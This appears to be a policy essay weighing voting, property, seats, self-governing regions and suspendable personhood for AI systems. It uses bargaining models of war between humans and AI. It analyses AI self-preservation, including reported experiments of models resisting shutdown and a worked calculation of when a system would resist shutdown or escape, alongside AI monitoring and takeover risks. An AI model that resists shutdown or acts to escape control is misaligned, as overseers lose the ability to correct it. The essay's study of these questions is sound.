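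A government may also exclude a group because it expects trouble from it, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. The researchers recorded each group's position before the fighting began and compared groups within the same country, but neither step rules this out. The data include only 27 rebellions by groups in government, so conclusions about them are uncertain.

The most surprising result is that groups with regional self-government but no place in the central government rebelled no more often than groups that shared national power. This suggests that control over one's own affairs might matter more for peace than a say in national government.

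Wimmer, Cederman and Min (2009) found that states that exclude much of their population from power face more armed rebellions, but that violent infighting becomes more likely when many rival elites share power in a divided state.

People who give up power may also turn to violence. In 1991 President Eyadéma of Togo, who had favoured his own ethnic group in the army and administration, had to agree to share power. He and his allies in the army were still senior partners in the new government, but they launched a coup later that year. If AI systems gained votes at humans' expense, some humans might react to their loss of power as Eyadéma did.

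### The fear of a partner who is growing stronger

Humans might attack first because they expect to be weaker later. This commitment problem is why Salib and Goldstein doubt welfare protections. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows how large an expected shift in power has to be before it causes a war that both sides would rather avoid.

Suppose a war would destroy 20 of 100 units of resources. Humans with even odds of winning could then expect 40 units from fighting now. If they wait until their chance of winning has fallen to 10%, the AI systems could expect 72 units from a war and would accept no bargain that gave them less, so humans could expect at most 28.

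| Humans' chance of winning later | What AI systems could expect from a later war | Most that humans could get in a later bargain | Humans' better choice now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 48 | 52 | Wait |
| 25% | 60 | 40 | Either |
| 10% | 72 | 28 | Fight |

Humans have a reason to fight now if the fall in their chance of winning, multiplied by what a war would leave, exceeds what the war would destroy. Here their chance falls by 40 percentage points, and a war would leave 80 and destroy 20. Humans therefore have a reason to fight now, because 40% of 80 is 32, which is more than 20.

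The speed of the shift also matters, because a slower one can prevent a war. Suppose the 100 units are a yearly income, and both sides value next year's income 5% less than this year's. The AI systems could offer to take nothing until they reach full strength and 72 a year after that. If humans' chance of winning a war fell steadily from 50% to 10% over three years, the offer would be worth about 38 a year to them, less than the 40 they could expect from fighting. If the fall took four years, the offer would be worth about 41, and both sides could prefer peace.

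Some concessions make matters worse because they strengthen the side that receives them. Powell mentions Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war, where control of the disputed territory would affect who had the advantage in a later conflict. The vote is a concession of this kind, because AI systems could use it to gain more votes, and humans who foresaw this would have a reason to act before they became a minority. AI systems could also use money to gain strength, but money would not let them change the rules directly, as votes could.

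Salib and Goldstein recognise a similar danger in three other rights, which they would refuse to AI systems:

- A right to improve themselves could make AI systems much stronger so quickly that humans' other promises to them stopped being believable.
- A right to reproduce could let AI systems outnumber humans many times over.
- A right to privacy could hide new abilities, so that each side misjudged its chances in a war and found compromise harder.

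AI systems with the vote could campaign for all three rights. Anyone who is sure that these rights would reduce safety will therefore find it hard to stay neutral about the vote, unless a constitution prevents any majority from granting those rights.

Openness about AI systems' strength might ease humans' fears. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises an article he wrote with Alexandre Debs. They argue that large, rapid shifts in power mostly come from military investment and rarely from economic growth. If rivals can see the investment, the investing state expects them to attack and so doesn't invest. Preventive war in such cases therefore requires uncertainty about the investment. By analogy, humans who could see how much computing power AI systems controlled, and what they were doing with it, would have less reason to strike early. But openness would help less if AI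 systems grew stronger simply because the economy relied on them more every year.

Peace can also leave one side worse off than war if that side has to spend heavily on guarding against an attack. If humans received 50 of the 100 units each year but had to spend 15 on defences and monitoring, they would keep 35, less than the 40 they could expect from war. Powell describes this as a separate cause of war because it doesn't require any shift in power. Rights that made AI systems harder to inspect would increase the amount humans had to spend on monitoring.

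Powell's argument is logically clear but difficult to test. According to *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, researchers need to measure how leaders expected the balance of power to change, and how it actually changed is a poor substitute.

### Who needs the guarantee?

Powell points out that his argument and Acemoglu and Robinson's share a mechanism. In both, one side is strong now but will be weaker later, and the other side cannot commit to treating it generously then. In nineteenth-century Britain, the poor were temporarily strong, and the vote protected what they had won.

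If AI systems as a whole are growing stronger, humans are the side whose strength is temporary, so by the same logic humans need a lasting guarantee. Giving AI systems the vote would protect the side that needs protection less and speed up the shift in power that humans fear. On this reading, Acemoglu and Robinson's model supports keeping political power in human hands.

An individual AI system may see things differently, because a model whose developer will replace it within two years has influence now and expects to lose it, much like British workers in a bad year. The vote would reassure such a model only if it expected to be running at the next election, so protection from deletion would matter more to it. The vote would also reassure AI systems more if they had property that legislators could take, and if they expected humans to become better at controlling them.

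Elections can prevent wars by settling who wins with less destruction. Powell argues that even when two sides want something they cannot divide, they could draw lots with the same odds as a war and save everything that the fighting would have destroyed. An election does something similar if the losers expect another chance to win. Elections work less well when a side's votes do not match its strength. Suppose winning is worth 100, and AI systems have an even chance in a war but only a 10% chance in an election. They would expect 40 from fighting, after wartime losses, and 10 from voting, so trade would have to be worth another 30 to them to keep them peaceful. If AI systems had enough votes to win regularly, humans would have to trust them to hold the next election fairly.

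The history of the franchise is a better guide to why groups distrust promises than to what happens after they get the vote. Lord Elcho, who opposed the 1867 reform, feared "enabling the poor to tax the rich". The poor did tax the rich once they could vote, but rich families mostly stayed rich. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor cannot raise taxes beyond the point at which the rich would move their wealth out of the taxed economy. Humans would have no similar way to avoid an AI majority's laws on land, food or energy.

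Britain's new voters also could not multiply between elections, and they did not vote as a bloc, since many workers supported the Conservatives. They needed much the same things as the people who had governed them. The ethnic groups in the data on rebellion resemble these voters in these ways, so neither body of evidence covers voters that can be copied.

British elites also had time to see how each group of new voters behaved. Parliament extended the franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884, with several elections between each reform and the next. AI systems could change more between two elections than the British electorate did between those reforms.

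## Which arrangements lie between full political rights and none?

Governments would have choices between granting AI systems the vote and refusing it, even if the systems changed too quickly for governments to extend the vote in stages, as Britain did. They could simply protect AI systems from harm, or let them trade but keep their money out of politics. They could give AI systems a few seats in parliament or human trustees, or let them govern themselves somewhere else. They could also grant AI systems full rights but keep the power to suspend those rights.

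Each arrangement would give AI systems some power over people and leave those systems some reason to use deceit or force. Each would also need enforcement against AI systems and against people who would gain by breaking their promises. The table gives rough judgements.

| Arrangement | Power over people | Grievance left | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare protections alone | Little, unless they prevent retraining | Large, since systems own nothing | Weak, except for cheap protections |
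| Private-law rights without political spending | Moderate, through wealth | Moderate, since hostile laws remain possible | Fair for donations, poor for persuasion |
| Fixed share of seats | Small, but decisive in an evenly split parliament | Moderate, and larger as the AI population grows | Good, since seats are easy to count |
| Human trustees | Little, if trustees use their own judgement | Large for systems that can speak for themselves | Fair |
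| Separate jurisdictions | Little at first, possibly overwhelming later | Small | Poor once one side is much stronger |
| Full rights with suspension | Large | Small, except for suspended systems | Good at first, weaker as AI voters gain influence |

### Protection from harm

Welfare protections can interfere with safety work, even though they seem like the safest choice because they give AI systems no say over anyone else. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe ten wrongs that developers could easily commit while trying to make an AI system's goals match human ones. Their argument applies to any system with a non-negligible chance of having its own interests.

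In one thought experiment, a company around 2080 builds Emma, an emulation of a human brain, from scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma needs the equivalent of several million years of trial and error before she can think coherently. For part of that time she probably has emotions and broken thoughts, like someone dreaming or in psychosis. The company then secretly places her in virtual situations to see how she behaves. Developers also rely on confining AI systems, surveilling them and changing their goals, which would be serious wrongs if done to a human being without good reason.

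A law strict enough to protect Emma would forbid much of this work. If the law allowed the work, she would have good reason to resent her makers. Bradley and Saad think developers should delay creating such a system until they have solved these problems, though the two don't claim that aligning one ethically is impossible.

Some protections would be much less burdensome. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that training produces and that define a model) of every model it releases publicly, for at least as long as the company exists. A law could require the same of every developer, and inspectors could easily check compliance. Salib and Goldstein doubt welfare protections because owners always gain by taking them back, but an owner would gain little by breaking a storage rule. Such a rule would remove the threat of deletion, but it wouldn't help a system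 that wanted to keep working or keep what it earned.

### Trade without politics

Private-law rights give an AI system something to lose. A court can fine a system that owns property, or bar it from a line of business, much as a state can take away a dishonest lawyer's licence. Salib and Goldstein would use this to impose duties on AI systems. The law would recognise a system's contracts and property only while it did not use its wealth to become more dangerous to people. It could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve its own abilities without human oversight. It might also have to keep records of how it used its computing power and give regulators copies of its weights. One version would forbid AI systems to get better at certain jobs that people still do best, so that people and AI systems would continue to need each other.

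Ordinary damages would not enforce these duties, because buying political influence may harm nobody at the time. Salib and Goldstein would instead base the penalty on how far the violation moved the system towards being ungovernable. Suppose an AI-run company spends $1 million campaigning against a rule that costs it $10 million a year, and expects the repeal to last five years, for a net gain of $49 million. If regulators catch one such company in five, the fine has to exceed $245 million for the campaign to lose money on average. Many companies could not pay that, so deterrence would depend mainly on the threat of losing the right to trade. Salib and Goldstein also warn against penalties so heavy that AI systems could no longer do ordinary business, though they expect capable systems to find compliance easy.

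American law already lets some people trade freely while keeping their money out of elections. Federal law bars foreign nationals, except permanent residents, from donating to candidates or paying for advertisements urging people to vote for them. Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer working in New York on a temporary visa, wanted to give money to candidates and hand out flyers in Central Park supporting President Obama's re-election. In *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission* (2011), three federal judges upheld the ban. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote that the country has a compelling interest in limiting foreign citizens' part in its self-government. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2012 without an opinion.

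Bluman could earn a salary, sign a lease and sue his landlord, so his case is a close precedent for giving AI systems only private-law rights. Election regulations go further and forbid foreign nationals to take part in an American company's decisions about election spending. If the same rule applied to AI managers, an AI-run company could donate to a super PAC only if a human made the decision. But a human who signed whatever the AI manager recommended would formally satisfy the rule.

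The precedent has other limits. The judges interpreted the ban as allowing foreigners to argue about political issues, and did not decide whether Congress could prohibit that too. Under the same rule, an AI system could pay for advertisements against a tax on computing power as long as the advertisements did not urge a vote for or against a candidate. Enforcement is also slow. In 2015 an American company with Chinese owners gave $1.3 million to a super PAC supporting Jeb Bush for president. The fines came in 2019 and totalled $940,000, less than the donation.

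An AI system would also lack the protection Bluman had as a Canadian citizen, so the same ban would give it a larger grievance.

### Seats and trustees

A legislature could instead give AI systems a fixed number of seats. They would then not gain representation by copying themselves, because a billion systems would elect as many members as a thousand.

New Zealand has reserved seats in parliament for Māori voters since 1867. It kept the number at four until 1996 regardless of the size of the Māori population, which many Māori resented. The number now depends partly on how many voters choose to register on the Māori roll. That is fairer, but the same rule for AI systems would bring back the copying problem, so the number of AI seats would have to stay fixed. The same grievance would then grow with the AI population.

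Even a few seats can give AI systems a lot of power. Suppose a parliament has 100 members, of whom 48 belong to one human party, 47 to another and 5 represent AI systems. Any two of these groups can form a majority, so the five AI members have as much bargaining power as a party almost ten times their size. The constitution could limit this power by requiring every law to win a majority of the 95 human members as well as a majority of the whole parliament. The AI members could then block a law that had only 48, 49 or 50 human votes, but they could not pass a law that most human members opposed.

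It would also matter who chose the AI members. India reserves seats for castes that Hindu society once treated as untouchable, but all voters in the district elect the members. A similar rule would let people choose among AI candidates, which would favour those they trusted. AI systems might reasonably doubt that such members represented them.

Human trustees could represent AI systems that have no vote. Donaldson and Kymlicka want people to interpret what domesticated animals need, and New Zealand's Whanganui River has two human guardians, one chosen by the government and one by the river's Māori tribes. Unlike a river, an AI system could say what it wanted and object if its trustee misunderstood it. That would make it easier to tell whether the trustee was doing the job, but harder to explain why the system needed one. If a trustee voted in parliament simply as the system wished, the system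 would in effect have a vote.

Trustees make more sense for a system that cannot speak. Alexander and Simon propose that every AI system with legal rights should choose an agent, either a person or a specialised AI system, to represent it if the authorities switch it off. The government would keep a register of these agents, as it does for people who have lost the capacity to decide for themselves.

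### A country of their own

Caviola suggests that humans and digital minds not share a legislature. Humans would govern Earth, and self-determining digital minds would govern the rest of the reachable universe. Digital minds could visit or work in human territory under some restrictions, but they could not vote there. People could keep using AI systems that had no experiences or were content to serve. Caviola compares this to the relationship between countries such as the United States and Canada, and calls the idea speculative.

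Some evidence supports this arrangement. Cederman and colleagues found that ethnic groups with regional self-government rebelled no more often than groups that shared national power. The arrangement would also make a ban on political spending easier to defend, because AI systems in human countries would be foreigners with a state of their own, as Bluman was.

For years, though, most AI systems would probably run in data centres on Earth and depend on people for electricity, so a self-governing region is a more realistic model than a separate planet. Åland, a group of Swedish-speaking islands that belongs to Finland, has governed itself for about a century under a settlement that also keeps military forces out. However, Åland has only about 30,000 people and no prospect of becoming stronger than Finland. An AI region that made its own laws could allow its members to copy themselves, improve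 themselves and keep secrets, the three freedoms that Salib and Goldstein would refuse. If its population doubled every year, it would be about a thousand times as large after ten years. People who foresaw this growth would have the motive for an early attack that Powell describes.

If AI systems governed their own region, no court could bind both its government and the human one, so the weaker government would depend on the stronger one to restrain itself. In 1984 China promised that Hong Kong's way of life would stay the same until 2047, but in 2020 it imposed a national security law that ended most open opposition there. An AI region would start as the weaker side, like Hong Kong, though humans might later take that position. Inspections could reassure both sides for a while, but they would also reduce the self-government meant to satisfy the AI systems.

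### Full rights with an off-switch

A country could give an AI system the same rights as a human being and still keep the power to switch it off, and Alexander and Simon think American law would allow this. Their argument depends on the difference between suspending a system reversibly and deleting it. They expect that AI systems with the standing of natural persons would have a right to continuity of existence, much like the human right to life, which would protect a system from deletion and let it remain a single individual over time.

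In their view, suspension would restrict the system's liberty without violating this right. Courts already let governments restrict liberty through quarantine, pretrial detention and the hospital confinement of people whose illness makes them dangerous. A prisoner experiences the sentence and grows older, whereas a suspended system experiences nothing. Courts also prefer the mildest measure that will prevent the harm, so a government would struggle to justify deletion where suspension was enough.

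Alexander and Simon sketch how this might work:

1. A trusted AI system without legal personhood watches for signs of danger and disables any system that shows them. AI persons also promise to report dangerous tendencies in themselves.
2. A board of humans and AI persons hears the case, with the agent speaking for the suspended system, and decides whether to restore it.
3. If the system stays off, the board reviews the case at set intervals. The government might have to show that no new method could correct the system without damaging its autonomy, because a suspension that never ended would amount to deletion.

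A system that had already done serious harm would face a trial with a higher standard of proof. The punishment might be permanent alteration or deletion, under the same standards as the death penalty.

They admit that suspending a system for what it might do could be the most controversial part of the plan. American law has some precedents, such as statutes that keep certain sex offenders confined after their sentences end, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1997.

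Yet a suspended system may lose future opportunities, although Alexander and Simon say it gives up none. If it came back after ten years, its customers would have gone elsewhere and its skills might be out of date. If it had wanted to prevent a particular war or finish a building with a friend, it might be too late.

The plan also covers fewer systems than its title suggests. Alexander and Simon would reserve personhood for systems that can reason, act morally, keep promises and remain the same individual over time, and that probably have feelings. They think today's language models don't qualify, because a single model runs as billions of brief, overlapping copies, with no lasting individual to hold responsible. A system that nobody could align, the kind most likely to need an off-switch, would probably not qualify either. Its owners could legally switch it off without a hearing, so it would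 have less reason to accept shutdown than a system with personhood. Alexander and Simon acknowledge that it would presumably resist.

### The case against rights

The best-known objection to AI rights is that they would make an off-switch illegal. Alexander and Simon attribute this worry to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the physicist Max Tegmark and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division.

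Futurism's *AI Godfather Warns That It's Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation* quotes Bengio as saying that giving AI systems rights would mean "we're not allowed to shut them down". He points to experiments in which models avoided or resisted shutdown. He also asks whether, if aliens visited and people discovered that they meant harm, people would offer them citizenship or defend themselves.

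Alexander and Simon answer the legal claim well, since governments lawfully confine people who have full rights. The aliens would not qualify for personhood under Alexander and Simon's criteria, because a being with hostile intentions fails the moral test, but someone would have to discover those intentions first. Bengio also fears that people will make bad decisions because they feel they are talking to someone. A review board could make the same mistake and restore a dangerous system because its members had grown fond of it.

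The essay *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"* argues that refusing a right to self-preservation also carries risks. A misaligned system might cooperate less, and if the system were conscious, the refusal could be serious mistreatment. Limited protection against deletion would address both risks while still allowing suspension.

Alexander and Simon suggest using Scientist AI, a design that Bengio himself proposed, to monitor other AI systems. It would be very good at solving problems but would have few lasting goals and few ways to act on the world. It could raise the alarm, but quickly disabling other AI systems would require the kind of power that the design is meant to leave out, so a person or a simple automatic mechanism would have to disable them.

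Suleyman's objection starts with how companies design their products. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's AI boss warns the illusion of conscious AI could trigger psychosis*, he wrote in 2025 that he mainly worried that people would believe in conscious AI so strongly that they would campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Suleyman wants companies to build AI that never claims to suffer or to want a life of its own. If every company did this, few systems would ask for rights. But training a system not to mention suffering would not stop any suffering, and it would remove one of the few ways for people to find out about it.

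Tegmark and Harari spoke at Davos in January 2026, in a discussion published under a title that calls granting robots rights and then building superintelligence the dumbest thing humans have ever done. The danger in that order is that rights granted to systems people can still switch off might then pass to systems they cannot. Tegmark also coordinated a declaration in March 2026 that calls for a ban on AI personhood.

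Alexander and Simon reply that a system's willingness to be switched off depends on what it expects to happen next. Suppose a system values continuing to run at 100 and thinks it has a 40% chance of escaping if it resists shutdown, and will otherwise be lost for good. Resisting is worth 40. The system will resist if complying means deletion, which is worth nothing to it, but will comply if it would be suspended with a 70% chance of returning, which is worth 70. A system with a 90% chance of escaping would resist either way. A legal guarantee can therefore make an off-switch more acceptable to systems of moderate power, but it cannot control a superintelligence.

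Alexander and Simon set citizenship aside, and natural persons do not automatically have the vote. If AI systems could vote, suspending them would affect elections. Copies of one model probably share its faults, so a dangerous flaw in one AI voter would be a reason to suspend every copy. A government could switch off 34,000 voters a week before a close election, and people might not know until later whether the danger was real. A rule against suspensions during campaigns would prevent this abuse, but a dangerous system would then know when to act. Giving AI systems the vote while keeping the power to switch them off would require leaving suspension decisions to people whom neither the government nor the AI voters could easily replace.

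### When should rights begin?

Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have private-law rights before the systems become strong enough to threaten people. Nobody is likely to know exactly when AI systems are about to become that strong, so a government must risk granting these rights too early or too late.

They would rather grant rights too early than too late. They think a bank account would not make a weak system dangerous, so they expect doing so to cause little harm. It might also show AI systems, before they are able to attack, that people mean to cooperate. The signal would be believable because people could have kept everything the weak systems produced. A stronger system built later could look at how people had treated its predecessors.

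Salib and Goldstein set a minimum standard of competence for giving AI systems contract rights. American courts let children cancel most contracts because a child with full contract rights would probably make foolish bargains. AI systems also make foolish bargains, and they cite a customer who talked a chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order. They suggest granting the rights as soon as a system can use them to its own benefit.

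Salib and Goldstein take most seriously the objection that an early grant of rights could be irreversible. Once AI systems had employees, customers and property throughout the economy, people might find it very hard to agree to revoke the systems' rights. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would need to do so only after something frightening had happened, such as a failed takeover attempt, and would then unite quickly. They note that after violent crimes, the usual problem is that the public forgets the rights of the accused. They add that if people had granted AI systems rights only to protect human safety, overriding those rights for the same reason would matter less morally.

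This reply works better for a failed coup than for the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which may involve no frightening event. It also weakens the case for the signal, because if people could easily cancel the rights of all AI systems after one of them attacked, a peaceful system would know that its property depended on how other systems behaved. The rights have to be hard enough to withdraw that AI systems believe in them, but not so hard that people can't correct a mistake.

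Suppose that moderately powerful AI systems are equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years, and that the chance of war is 40 percentage points higher if they have no rights when they arrive. Waiting five years to grant rights would then add 20 percentage points to the risk of war. Granting them now would be better only if the chance that doing so was an equally disastrous and irreversible mistake were below 20%. Anyone who believes, as Hoel and Aguirre do, that private-law rights lead to political ones would put the chance of such a mistake higher.

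The argument for acting early does not apply to voting rights, because a weak AI system's vote would count as much as a strong one's, and so would the vote of each of its copies.

### Too capable to vote?

Democracies usually deny people the vote because they lack something. Children lack maturity, foreigners lack citizenship, and some countries exclude adults who cannot manage their own affairs. Denying the vote to AI systems because they might be too good at politics would instead exclude them for having an ability.

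One of the ten wrongs on Bradley and Saad's list is wrongful disenfranchisement, which means excluding a being from political decisions in which it has a right to take part. Emma's case shows the difficulty, because her mind comes from the brains of thousands of able adults, all of whom could presumably vote. If she can think as well as they can and is bound by the same laws, nobody can say she fails the usual standard for voting.

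Some societies have excluded people because they were powerful. Members of the House of Lords cannot vote in British general elections, because they already sit in Parliament in their own right. In ancient Athens, citizens could vote to ostracize a man, sending him away for ten years without accusing him of anything. He kept his property and could come back, so ostracism is a fairly close precedent for an AI off-switch. Aristotle wrote that democracies used it against men who seemed too powerful because of their wealth or their friends. He was less sure what to do about someone of outstanding virtue, and thought the natural course was for everyone else to obey him, which is the conclusion that people who fear rule by benevolent machines are afraid of.

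Ability alone is a poor reason to exclude anyone, though. John Stuart Mill proposed in 1861 that educated people should have extra votes. Democracies rejected this, on the view that a vote protects a person's interests regardless of their intelligence. By the same reasoning, high intelligence should not disqualify anyone from voting. Few people think a brilliant immigrant endangers democracy by becoming a citizen and getting one vote.

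A better reason is that one AI system can be copied to make a million voters. This would not apply to every system. Alexander and Simon think it would be easiest to recognise a lasting individual in a robot that keeps its memories in its own hardware, does all its thinking there and has no backup. Such a robot would also be much harder to copy than a program, though a factory could still build many with the same design and opinions.

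Another possible reason is that a democracy may defend itself against those who would abolish it. The German political scientist Karl Loewenstein called this "militant democracy" in 1937, after the Nazis had used elections on their way to power. Germany's postwar constitution lets its Constitutional Court ban parties that aim to destroy the democratic order, and the court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. In 2017 it refused to ban the far-right NPD, finding that the party's aims were hostile to the constitution but that the party was too weak to achieve them.

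Under the German test, capability therefore matters only for a group that has already shown hostile aims. The test might justify excluding a misaligned system that had plotted to cancel elections, but it would not justify excluding a divergent system that obeyed the law and merely wanted cheaper electricity. The court also judges each party on evidence, whereas a law that refused the vote to all AI systems would exclude them without assessing each one.

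Such a law would have to be justified by the danger of copying and the difficulty of ever withdrawing the vote. Those reasons are strong while developers can duplicate a voter in minutes, and they would apply to Emma, whose makers could copy her as easily as any other program. They would be much weaker for a robot that nobody could copy, and a government that still refused it the vote would need a different reason.
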